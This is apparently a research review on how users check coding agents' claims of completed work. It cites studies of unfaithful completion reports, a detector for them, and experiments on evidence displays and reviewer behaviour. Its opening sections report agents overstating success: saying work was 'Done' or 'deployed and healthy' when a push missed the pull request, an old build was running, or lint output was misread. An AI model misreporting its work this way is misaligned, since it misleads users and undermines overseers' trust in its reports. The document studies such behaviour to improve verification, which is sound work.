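| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence, although its observations did not single out that component. |
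| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that its fix was in a pull request that had merged over an hour before the fix existed. |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims carry two labels.

Agents overstate success in several ways. In 110 claims, part of the promised work was missing. In 71, the software did not work under a condition the agent had said it would handle. For example, one agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. But the page requested 100 results in every search, so the new default never applied.

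In another 56 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof of the final effect. In one case, a rebuilt plugin passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds, but the test used a mock of the plugin's host program. The agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but the plugin hung on the next attempt.

These percentages describe errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded. Users can easily see that a feature doesn't work, but may never discover that the agent misread a log. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of those counted here.

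### Real evidence for a different claim

In many of these cases, the agent had done real work with real results. One agent had to resolve conflicts in a pull request from an outside contributor. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so the push did not update the pull request.

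The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and objected. The agent pushed again under the expected branch name, which changed nothing. It then found that it had been using the wrong repository, pushed the merged code to the contributor's copy and confirmed that the pull request was ready to merge.

The 225 passing tests were good evidence about the merged code but not about where the agent had sent it, because the same tests would have passed wherever it went. In the updating rule, the ratio for the claim "the pull request is fixed" was therefore exactly 1.

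Another agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The deployment system had returned a healthy result, but the result was for an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old program was still running without the fix and that the new build had not started.

The two errors call for different checks. In the first case, more test output would not have helped. The user needed to look at the pull request, as he did. In the second, the result named the version, so a user who saw it could have compared it with the version of the fix.

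### What a displayed log can expose

A log is most useful when the agent has misread it. One agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors and formatting, and filtered out everything except the summary line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean." Biome can print the same summary when it has found problems, and a later check found a formatting error. Yang and colleagues argue that users would have seen the mistake if the line had appeared beside the claim. That is plausible for users who know Biome, but others might take "No fixes applied" to mean that nothing needed fixing. Showing the unfiltered output would have been safer, since it would include any errors Biome found.

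An agent can read an accurate log correctly and still overstate its conclusion. In the case of the half-updated page, the build did pass, but a build log would not show the controls that the agent had forgotten. To find the error, the user has to compare the result with her request. In this sample, misreported observations made up 13 per cent of claims and overstated success 69 per cent, so displaying logs would probably help more with misreported observations than with overstated success. This is an inference from the kinds of error, since Yang and colleagues did not show logs to users.

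Accurate scores can mislead in the same way. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build complete AI agents from written requirements. The coding agents could test their work on two example cases per task, and the researchers scored the final products on six hidden ones. Products that scored 90 or more out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

Overstatements about the agent's own actions are easy to expose. The software around the agent can compare the files the user listed with the files the agent opened, as Smyth and colleagues did, and show which ones the agent skipped. Even a user who doesn't understand the code can then see that an agent which claims to have reviewed 40 files opened only 25.

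### Correct facts and wrong verdicts

A model can read check results correctly and still fail to draw the right conclusion from them. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, gave language models the records of individual checks and scored the facts they reported separately from their verdicts. In one condition, a Qwen3 model reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses. It gave the correct verdict in 32 of those 40 and wrongly declined to reach one in the other eight.

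A second experiment produced the opposite pattern. All 122 verdicts the models gave were correct, but only 95 of the 128 outputs also got the facts right and claimed no more than the check had covered. Sixteen misstated facts, and another eleven had the facts right but overstated what the check had covered. Users therefore can't assume that the rest of a report is accurate because its "passed" is correct. Both experiments used only a few tasks, with repeated responses on each.

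Gao also followed agents as they repaired real bugs. One bug was in a part of the web framework Django that handles a program's text output. Calling its "flush" operation should have sent any waiting text immediately, but did nothing. An agent changed the code so that every write triggered a flush, but calling the operation directly still did nothing.

The project's test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. The agent's version passed because the writes themselves triggered flushes. It failed when Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before the explicit call. It also crashed on outputs that accepted text but had no flush operation, which the original code had handled.

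The project's test was discriminating, and the agent ran it and accurately reported that it passed. Neither the log nor a replay on the old code would have revealed the error. To find it, a user would have had to ask which operation caused the flush that the test detected. Gao selected tasks with such mechanisms and used fairly small models, so the study shows how this can happen but not how often.

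### What it costs to challenge a claim

Yang and colleagues also traced what happened after users objected in 286 cases. Handling the problem took a mean of 4.29 further user turns (median 3). The agents' recorded response and execution time averaged 12.71 minutes, above the median of 5.57, because a tenth of the cases took more than 32 minutes.

The recorded time differs from the user's own time. It leaves out the gap between an agent's message and the user's next one, when the user may be reading or trying the software. It also includes repairs that an honest report would not have avoided, such as pushing the merged code to the right repository. It covers only claims that someone challenged. The shop's midnight fault would take up an assumed 180 minutes because nobody challenges the report until the end of the month.

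Users in these cases expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 per cent of 849 messages, compared with 17.90 per cent of messages from other sessions. A language model labelled the emotion in the 849 messages, and the researchers reviewed the labels. The rate was still 30.71 per cent after the researchers excluded the first objections. People also get annoyed when software keeps failing, even if the agent is honest about it, so the difference does not show how much of the dissatisfaction came from the false claim. The study also did not measure whether these users trusted the agent less afterwards.

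### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, to find unfaithful claims before a user does. It receives the report and the work record up to that point, picks out the claims it can check and compares each with the record. Its instructions are based on the categories of error found in the challenged claims. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

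They tested both on 2,356 claims from the randomly sampled reports. Precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged. The counts in the table follow from the published rates.

| Method | Unfaithful claims flagged | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 | 90.93% | 86.98% |
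| Simple request | 289 | 195 | 78 | 78.75% | 59.71% |

If FaithDetector raises no alarm about a claim, the chance that the claim is unfaithful falls from about 21 per cent to 3 per cent. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the list had a "Load more" button instead. FaithDetector flagged the difference and the simple request did not. One of its false alarms concerned a file that the agent reported creating without checking that it existed. The researchers accepted the agent's inference because a standard installation command normally creates that file.

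These results may be better than a user would get in practice. The researchers left out claims they could not settle, which are presumably also hard for a detector. They scored the detector against their own labels, which may share some of its errors, and took all the reports from SWE-chat. The comparison also doesn't show whether the error categories or some other part of the procedure accounted for the difference. Nobody has yet tested whether users who see the alarms make better decisions.

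A detector of this kind checks the report rather than the work. FaithDetector might flag the claim in the shop agent's bare report if it inferred from the record how the shop stores times. It might flag nothing in the documented report, where every line is true.

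## Experiments that put evidence in front of people

A limited search of research papers from September 2025 onwards found no experiment that gave developers a coding agent's finished work, some of it faulty, and randomly chose which developers also saw the agent's test runs. Such an experiment may exist, and it would let researchers compare how often each group catches faulty work and how often it rejects correct work.

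Recent experiments with coding agents vary something other than verification evidence. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), 16 people used the same agent, eight with a graph panel for following its changes and eight with only the chat. Both groups received acceptance tests for every task, so the comparison can't show what effect the tests had. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), 14 people used both Claude Code and an assistant that helps developers discover and state design decisions. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two security fixes, but told all of them that both passed the relevant tests.

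Other studies cover parts of the missing experiment, but none used a coding agent. Two gave programmers AI-written functions. One varied how easily the programmers could see what the code did, and the other varied whether they judged tests first. A third study gave people a web agent's work record in two forms. A large series of experiments with maze puzzles directly measured how often people accept an AI's wrong answers.

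### Watching the values as the code runs

Developers can usually run an AI's code themselves, so showing them the results saves effort but may not tell them anything they couldn't have found out. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether saving that effort matters in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*. They built a Python editor that offers five AI-written suggestions. When the user previews one, the editor shows the variables' values next to each line and updates them with every edit. Eight participants had this display. Nine others used the same editor with a "Run" button and an output window instead, and had to add print commands to see the same values.

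Fifteen of the 17 participants were students and two were professional engineers. Everyone judged the same suggestions for two tasks and had ten minutes per task. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a text, breaking ties alphabetically, and none of the five suggestions was correct. The other task was to compute statistics from a table about dogs, and two of the five suggestions were correct. The researchers counted a judgement as successful if the participant submitted a correct program, or identified the faults but ran out of time to fix them.

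All six failures occurred in the group without the display. On the letter task, three people submitted a faulty program without noticing the error. On the dog task, three people ran out of time before working out which suggestions were correct. Ferdowsi and colleagues call the second outcome under-reliance, although these participants failed to recognize correct code in time rather than rejecting it.

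With so few people, chance could easily have produced this pattern. If the display made no difference, three failures among these 17 people would all fall in the same group about one time in five (the reported p = .206, which applies to each task separately). The six failures are also not independent, because one participant failed both tasks. Five of the nine participants without the display failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had it. The same statistical test gives p = .03 for that comparison, but the comparison was chosen after seeing the results and mixes two kinds of failure.

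Of the three people who accepted a faulty program, one never ran it. The other two ran only one suggestion on the supplied text and did not notice that two pairs of letters were equally common. One of them had relied partly on a comment at the top of the code that incorrectly described the program as resolving ties alphabetically. An unfaithful completion report can mislead a user in the same way. In the group with the display, five of the eight found the problem when they saw equal counts among the intermediate values, and the other three found it by reading the code or writing their own test cases.

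A display like this might have helped the shop's developer. Her agent's test passed, but the display would have shown the end of the period as "31 March, 00:00" beside the line that selects the orders. She would still have had to notice that the time was midnight and realize what that meant.

The display changed how people worked. On the dog task, participants who had it spent a median of 14 per cent of their time in the panel where they could only read the suggestions, compared with 30 per cent for the others (p = .02). On the letter task, the figures were 25 and 37 per cent (p = .14). Confidence in the result did not differ significantly on either task, and on the letter task the people without the display were, if anything, more confident that their program worked on the text they had tried.

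### Approving tests before choosing the code

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge tests before seeing any code, whereas the developer in the shop example receives a test result. Their system, TiCoder, generates several candidate programs and several tests, and runs every test on every program. It then asks the user whether a particular test should pass, and discards the programs whose result doesn't match the answer.

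TiCoder asks the user about the tests on which the code candidates disagree most, so that her answers eliminate some of them. It scores each test by counting the candidates that pass and those that fail, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. With four candidates, a test that two pass scores 1, a test that only one passes scores 1/3, and a test that all four pass scores 0.

Fifteen programmers took part in the experiment, six from industry and nine from academia. Each completed three tasks, using a different assistant for each, and the researchers balanced the pairings and the order. Every task offered four faulty programs written by GPT-3.5 and one correct program. Participants had to identify the correct one, or report that there was none.

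| Assistant | What the user did first | Correct judgements | Mean time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | Nothing | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Pass or fail | Decided whether each of two tests should pass | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Expected output | Supplied the right output for each of two tests | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40 to 84 per cent was significant (p = .001), but the rise from 40 to 64 per cent was not. The differences in time were not significant either, so judging the tests did not noticeably slow people down.

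Users who judged the tests correctly also had fewer programs left to choose from, so the result is not purely an effect of seeing tests. Someone guessing among five programs would be right 20 per cent of the time, and among the three or four that remained, 25 to 33 per cent. The smaller choice seems unlikely to account for the whole increase, although TiCoder may have removed the most tempting wrong programs. Participants could also run the tests on the remaining programs. Among those not given tests, one person who chose wrongly on the first task ran nothing, and two wrote their own tests, which missed the fault.

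Participants were good, but not perfect, at judging tests. On one task, both generated tests expected the wrong result (one treated "Hello_world" as if it were all lower case), and everyone who had to decide whether these tests should pass rejected them. Another test concerned the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the expected answer, 0, agreed with it, but when participants had to supply the answer themselves, half gave 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have caught the error if the generated test had expected 3.

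A plausible expected value may therefore lead a user to approve an agent's misunderstanding. But the questions can be very easy to answer. The shop's bookkeeper could say, without reading any code, whether an order placed at 3 p.m. on 31 March belongs in the March report. TiCoder would show her the question only if its candidate programs handled such an order in different ways. If every candidate ended the report at midnight, the test would score 0 and TiCoder would not show her the question.

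Both experiments used assistants that suggested short functions, as was usual in 2023 and 2024. Current agents change many files and run tests themselves. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) builds on TiCoder, which he helped develop. He argues that tools should help people approve tests and other checkable specifications, especially for ambiguous requests, because people now often accept code without reading it. As evidence that this helps developers judge code, he still cites the same 15-person experiment, whose participants he describes as professional developers, although most came from academia. The later research he surveys mainly concerns whether AI can generate good specifications, which the idea depends on, but it does not show how users of coding agents would respond.

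### Checking what a web agent did

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) comes closer to the decision that users of coding agents face, because its participants had to judge an agent's finished work. The agent answered questions by searching and filtering websites, for example to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. In 96 such tasks, agents took an average of 12.3 steps, of which only 3.1 were needed to check the answer. The rest included failed attempts, abandoned searches and pages visited only to reach other pages.

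HANSEL uses a language model to pick the web pages the agent relied on. It reopens each page with the agent's search terms and filters in place, then highlights the relevant parts. The pages are live, so if the agent searched the wrong town, the user can correct the location and see the new results immediately.

Fourteen people each checked eight answers, four with HANSEL and four with an ordinary chat display that linked to the agent's sources. Both displays included the full step-by-step record, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without evidence. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants could accept an answer or replace it with their own. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

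| | Chat display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer submitted when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| Correct answer submitted when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Correct answer submitted overall | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Mean time, where the submitted answer was correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Mean confidence (1–7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

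HANSEL made checking quicker (p < .001), and participants reported less effort. With the chat display, they often repeated the agent's search in their own browser. With HANSEL, they finished half of their correct checks without leaving the interface, compared with 2 of 42 with the chat display. But participants made only two more correct submissions with HANSEL in each of the first two rows, and the overall difference in accuracy was not significant (p = .29).

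The second row may understate how often participants caught wrong answers, because a participant who rejected one still had to find the right answer. Even with HANSEL, nine of the 28 wrong answers that people checked led to a wrong submission. Some participants accepted the answer once they saw that the agent had taken the expected steps, without checking whether those steps were right. Zhang and colleagues warn that the display may lead people to trust the evidence too much. The display also omits about 14 per cent of the relevant pages, and users who start from a selection may not think to look for the rest.

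The time saving probably also applies to code when users can see and operate the result. A coding agent could open the shop's March report with its test order loaded and let the developer change the order's time. It could also separate the few informative commands in its work record from the many that didn't help.

The accuracy results are harder to apply to coding agents. Each web task had one correct answer, which people from law or business could recognize on a page. A code change has to work for inputs that are not on the screen, and recognizing a fault may require knowing the rest of the program. The participants also knew that the researchers were watching and wanted correct answers, so they may have checked more carefully than they would at work.

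### Why people skip a check

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, then evidence that is easier to use should reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Earlier studies had often found that people accept an AI's wrong answers just as readily when it explains them. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people in most of those studies had little reason to check the explanation, because checking it took about as much effort as doing the task. Some researchers had instead blamed biases in human thinking.

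This is close to the rule for when a further check is worthwhile, except that people weigh the effort and the benefit informally. The researchers varied both by using mazes with four possible exits. An AI recommended one exit and was wrong in a fifth of the mazes. Some participants saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

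In the first experiment, with 340 people, those who saw only the recommendation accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were the hardest to solve unaided. The estimated reduction was 1.74 (95 per cent credible interval 0.89 to 2.76), measured as a coefficient in a statistical model, not in percentage points. The route made no detectable difference in small or medium mazes, though it may have helped in medium ones, where the estimated reduction was 0.92 on the same scale (−0.31 to 2.08).

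The second experiment gave people the same route in words, such as "left, left, up, right". These participants accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as many as people who saw no route. In a small exploratory experiment, the researchers made the mistake obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

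In an experiment with 114 people, overreliance also fell when the bonus for each maze solved correctly rose from 1 cent to 50 cents (estimate 0.93, interval 0.41 to 1.46). People apparently adjust their checking to the stakes, even if they do not calculate anything.

For coding agents, a raw log of 214 tests resembles the written directions, and a side-by-side comparison of the March orders and the payment provider's list resembles the highlighted route. Checking takes considerable effort in programming. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites a study in which checking took 22.4 per cent of the session.

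But anyone who followed the route of a wrong answer in the mazes would reach a wall. Errors in code are often harder to detect, because faulty code may produce the same passing output as correct code. When it does, making the output easier to read reduces the effort of checking it but doesn't help the user find the fault.

### Explanations that allow an answer to be checked

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, it matters much less whether the explanation accurately describes the AI's reasoning.

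To support this, Fok and Weld classified 29 comparisons from earlier research. In five, the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did equally well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the comparisons, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment designed to test the theory.

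If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at once. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights some words of praise, the reader can't be sure, because the rest of the review may be negative. A coding agent's account of why its fix works is usually more like the highlighted praise. The account can be accurate and persuasive even if the fix is wrong.

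Some evidence can confirm only one of two possible answers. A valid route proves that a maze has a solution, but an invalid route doesn't prove that it has none. If a test itself is right, failing it proves that the code is faulty, but passing it doesn't prove that the code is correct.

Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where an AI identifies one exit as the nearest and shows the route to it. The user can confirm that the route works, but not that it is the shortest. They predict that users would make better decisions if shown the shortest route to every exit, but not if shown only this one. They have not tested this prediction. The shop's problem has the same structure. The agent showed that one order from 31 March now appears in the report, but the bookkeeper needs to know that no order is missing, which only the complete list of payments can show.

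Fok and Weld also object to calling it overreliance whenever someone accepts a wrong answer, because a sensible decision can turn out badly. They would judge reliance by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what the person could know at the time. If the shop's developer accepts work with an 8 per cent chance of a fault because the expected benefit of checking is too small to justify it, her decision is reasonable even if the fault is there, but it would still count as a miss in the catch rate. This is a good reason not to judge a user by one outcome, though the catch rate remains useful over many tasks, particularly when the evidence shown could have exposed the missed faults.

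### Confidence scores and highlighted code

A confidence score gives the user very little to verify. Language models generate text in small pieces called tokens and assign each one a probability. A tool can average these probabilities to score a whole suggestion. A user could rely on this score to decide when to look more carefully, if it were generally higher for good suggestions than for bad ones.

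*Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* (Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared scores of this kind with whether developers accepted the code suggestions. The researchers used 24.8 million records of suggestions from about 760,000 devices, collected over six months in 2025. Developers accepted 26 per cent of the suggestions. The raw scores were much too high, so the researchers adjusted them with a standard statistical method and tested how well the adjusted scores predicted acceptance.

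They measured the error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for accepted, 0 for rejected), so lower is better. Predicting the average acceptance rate of 26 per cent for every suggestion gives a score of 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.192. The raw confidence scores got 0.300 and the adjusted ones 0.195. The adjustment removed most of the exaggeration, but the scores still predicted slightly less well than the average acceptance rate. Adjusting them separately for each developer made them about 2 per cent better than a simple average.

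Confidence may still help in judging correctness, because acceptance is an imperfect measure of it. Developers reject correct suggestions that they don't want and accept faulty ones that look right. Earlier studies that used passing tests as the outcome found that confidence predicted it better. The study also measured only the scores' predictive value, so its evidence on showing them to developers is limited to opinions. In a survey of 153 professional developers, two proposed displays each received a median usefulness rating of 3 out of 5. Five developers interviewed beforehand wanted reasons as well as scores, because a score alone was not enough to act on.

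Highlighting uncertain code is more specific because it shows the user where to look. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 employees of a technology company each corrected three AI-written functions, with up to ten minutes for each. One function had no highlights. In another, the editor highlighted tokens the model had assigned a low probability. In the third, it highlighted tokens that programmers were likely to edit. Participants could run the code and a set of tests at any time.

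| Highlighted code | Mean time | Tests passed | Highlighted tokens left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 minutes | 38.3% | n/a |
| Low-probability tokens | 9.58 minutes | 30.0% | 73.9% |
| Tokens likely to be edited | 8.61 minutes | 50.0% | 35.3% |

People worked significantly faster when highlights marked likely edits than when highlights marked low-probability tokens. The differences in tests passed were not significant (p = .145), and with 30 people the experiment could have missed a real effect.

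The two kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of code but in different places. In one function, the low-probability highlights marked the correct word "def" at the start and missed obvious errors such as a misnamed function. A model can assign low probability to correct code because several continuations are equally good, and it can assign high probability to code that is wrong. The highlights on likely edits fell mostly on real errors, but the researchers had derived them from changes that six other programmers made to the same functions. A tool would have to predict such edits for new code, and its highlights would probably be less accurate.

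Even good highlights can miss a fault. In one function, the only highlighted token was a superfluous "0". Deleting it made all the available tests pass, but the function still failed on one unusual input that no test covered. A user who followed the highlight and ran the tests would have had two signals that the fix was correct when it was incomplete.

### Acting on evidence or taking comfort in it

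If evidence works only by reassuring people, they should feel more confident and accept more of the AI's work, whether it is right or wrong. They should catch more faults if evidence works because they can use it to check the work, and in that case the same information should help them less when it is inconvenient to use.

The maze experiments separate these possibilities best. The written directions had no detectable effect on overreliance, although they contained the same information as the highlighted route and looked just as much like an explanation. They should have increased overreliance if explanations were reassuring in themselves. The highlighted route, which people could check at a glance, reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes. The two programming experiments also fit this account. Users of TiCoder's pass-or-fail version made about twice as many correct judgements, but their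 confidence did not rise significantly (from 13.5 to 15.9 on a 20-point scale). People who saw live values made fewer mistakes than the others but were no more confident.

Displaying evidence can help people check, but it can also make them more confident than their checking justifies. With HANSEL, confidence rose by 1.2 points out of 7 without a detectable gain in accuracy. Fok and Weld cite research in which explanations increased trust regardless of their quality, and *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found higher reported trust with full explanations than with none.

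People may also become more confident in themselves without trusting the agent more. *Rasoi* (2026) describes a tool that uses a visual comparison to show the structural changes a coding agent has made. Ten of its 12 test users agreed that it made them more confident in their own understanding of the system, but only two agreed that it increased their trust in the agent. One participant thought that this confidence could lead to trust, since a developer who checks an agent's work and finds it right will expect similar work to be right. These self-reports don't show whether the users understood the changes correctly, but they suggest that a questionnaire about trust in the agent could miss much of a good display's effect on users.

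The shop's developer can do little with the line "214 passed" except believe it or start a separate check. If she could rerun a test with a different order, she could find the midnight fault. If the maze results carry over, she is more likely to try this when she only has to change the time on the screen than when she has to set up the test herself.

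## What reviewers say they require and what they do

The participants in those experiments judged short programs, search results or puzzles because a researcher had asked them to. At work, developers decide for themselves how much evidence to demand, often many times a day. Developers have described their standards in surveys, and tool makers have counted some of their decisions. The standards they describe look much stricter than the recorded behaviour, but the surveys and counts cover different people and often different decisions.

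### A higher bar for AI work

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries matched questions about pull requests by human developers and pull requests generated mainly by AI. About 78 per cent of respondents had reviewed at least ten pull requests generated mainly by AI, and nearly half had reviewed more than 40.

Before examining a change in detail, 64.9 per cent of respondents trusted AI work less than human work, 24.3 per cent trusted both equally and 10.9 per cent trusted AI work more. Respondents then answered questions about what most often convinces them that they have verified a change well enough to approve it, and what they would do if part of a change was probably correct but they could not verify it in time.

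| Question | Answer | Human work | AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is enough to approve? | Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| | Her own reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| | An explanation of the change | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| What if a doubt remains? | Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| | Approve and document the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| | Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
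| | Block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The differences for explanations and for asking another reviewer were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The others were.

For complicated logic, 65.0 per cent of reviewers said they run or inspect the tests when the author is an AI, compared with 52.1 per cent when the author is human. Missing or weak tests were about as common a reason to stop reviewing in both cases (46.9 and 47.7 per cent), but good tests are less often enough for approval when the author is an AI. This caution is reasonable if, as Xu and Wu found, nearly half of an agent's passing checks could not have exposed the bug.

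A reviewer's own reasoning has the advantage of being independent of the agent, but it may still be poor evidence. In the TiCoder experiment, programmers who had no tests to judge beforehand reached the right verdict only 40 per cent of the time. It is also unclear how the respondents reason. A smaller share traced complicated logic in their heads for AI work than for human work (46.2 against 56.4 per cent), although reasoning through critical cases had become the main ground for approval. Some may reason with the program running. When respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they take, running the code moved up from an average rank of 5.98 for human work to 4.91 for AI work.

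Blocking a change that is probably right can be sensible. Suppose the shop's developer had no way to check the agent's fix. She would lose 180 minutes by accepting a faulty fix and 60 minutes by discarding a correct one, so the expected losses are equal when the chance of a fault is 25 per cent. She should accept a fix with a 20 per cent chance of a fault and discard one with a 30 per cent chance, though both are probably correct. Blocking a change until someone resolves the doubt usually wastes less than discarding it, which lowers the threshold below 25 per cent. The threshold doesn't depend on who wrote the code, so being stricter with AI work makes sense only if it is more often faulty, if its faults do more damage or if rejecting it wastes less.

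Some of what reviewers wanted has little to do with correctness. Unclear ownership was a reason to stop reviewing AI work for 29.3 per cent of them, and human work for 14.6 per cent. Asked what would be most useful at the start of a review, 33.9 per cent chose a person's statement that she can explain and maintain the AI's change, about twice the share for human work. The share who chose a small reproduction of the problem or a test written first was no higher for AI work, and may have been lower (37.7 per cent, compared with 45.2 per cent for human work). More test output would not meet the demand for a person who can answer questions, and someone working alone with an agent has no such person to ask.

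### What the form of the questions may add

Both versions of each question appeared on the same page, always with the human one first. A respondent who had just said that good tests are enough for a colleague's work then saw the same question about an AI's work, which invites a contrast. Showing half the respondents the AI version first would have shown how much the order mattered. Respondents may also have pictured different changes, such as a careful fix by a colleague and a sprawling rewrite by an AI, in which case their answers reflect the kind of change as well as who wrote it.

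The contrast was absent for 50.2 per cent of respondents, who named the same ground for approval in both cases. The sample came mainly from people visible in open-source projects and on LinkedIn, and those with strong opinions about AI code may have been more willing to answer. The percentages are therefore better evidence that reviewers have different worries about AI work than of how common those worries are.

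*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a similar pattern for changes that had passed continuous integration. Reviewers rated how willing they were to accept eight kinds of change without asking for more explanation. For every kind, more reviewers rated the AI version lower than rated it higher. The gap was smallest for added tests (81 lower, 39 higher) and largest for refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does (146 lower, 21 higher). The result for refactors is slightly surprising, because a refactor should leave the existing tests passing, so a pass is relevant evidence. Reviewers may suspect that the tests do not cover everything the old code did.

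Here too the AI question always came second, and it was specifically about additional human explanation. The paper therefore treats the gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship. The gaps did not vary detectably with participants' code review experience.

### What users of coding agents say they check

Rahman and colleagues' respondents described how they review pull requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents themselves, about a third of them freelance or independent developers. Its respondents could choose several ways of reviewing an agent's code.

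| Way of reviewing the agent's code | Share who use it |
|---|---|
| Compare the result with the requirements | 63% |
| Read the line-by-line changes | 56% |
| Try to understand the approach | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests or continuous integration | 38% |
| Ask another developer | 21% |
| Use another AI tool | 12% |

The 38 per cent is well below the 65 per cent of Rahman and colleagues' respondents who run or inspect tests, but one question was about how people review an agent's code in general, and the other was about how reviewers verify complicated logic in a pull request. Freelancers are probably also less likely to have a server that runs the tests for them.

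These developers gave their agents the most autonomy in testing. On a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work, 53 per cent chose one of the two highest levels for testing, compared with 39 per cent for security and 34 per cent for planning. Many users thus supervise the agent least when it is producing the evidence about its own work.

Only 41 of the 203 respondents (20 per cent) said they log or audit what their agents do, although 41 per cent often saw an agent say a task was complete when parts were missing or broken. In 35 per cent of 175 answers about what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, respondents wanted to see more of what the agent does and why, or wanted it to ask instead of guessing and to communicate candidly.

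Fifty-two per cent of respondents said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. But 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code, and 50 per cent said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Agreement with that last statement was somewhat higher among people who found it demanding to monitor an agent while doing other work. These developers rely on the code to save time, without much trust in it, and better evidence of correctness would help them only if it took little effort to use.

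Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command or open a file, and respondents who review code carefully did not reliably check these requests more closely than others did. Of the respondents who carefully review most or all code, 61 per cent often approve at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the other respondents. That difference could easily be chance. However, people who read the line-by-line changes did look more closely at four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to passwords.

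Respondents who knew about risks were not more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

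These are self-reports, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. The researchers also had to discard most of the 583 submissions they received, including 251 that were completed too quickly. Many of the 583 came from people who could claim a six-dollar payment.

### The same code under different labels

If reviewers hold AI work to a higher standard, telling them that an AI wrote a piece of code should change their decisions about it. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) tested this with 385 participants, who reviewed a code change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to it. The experiment varied whether the revision was labeled as human or AI work and whether the code was simple or complex. The researchers knew which revisions were correct, so they could separately count the faulty revisions that participants accepted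 and the correct ones they rejected. Measuring calibrated reliance requires both counts.

The label had no statistically supported effect, but complexity did. Reviewers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex. In the maze tasks, people also accepted more of an AI's wrong answers when the answers were harder to check. This is worrying for users of coding agents, because review may be least effective on the code that most needs it. Agents' changes often span several files, and in Wu and colleagues' survey, 55 per cent said that large or multi-file changes were hard to review.

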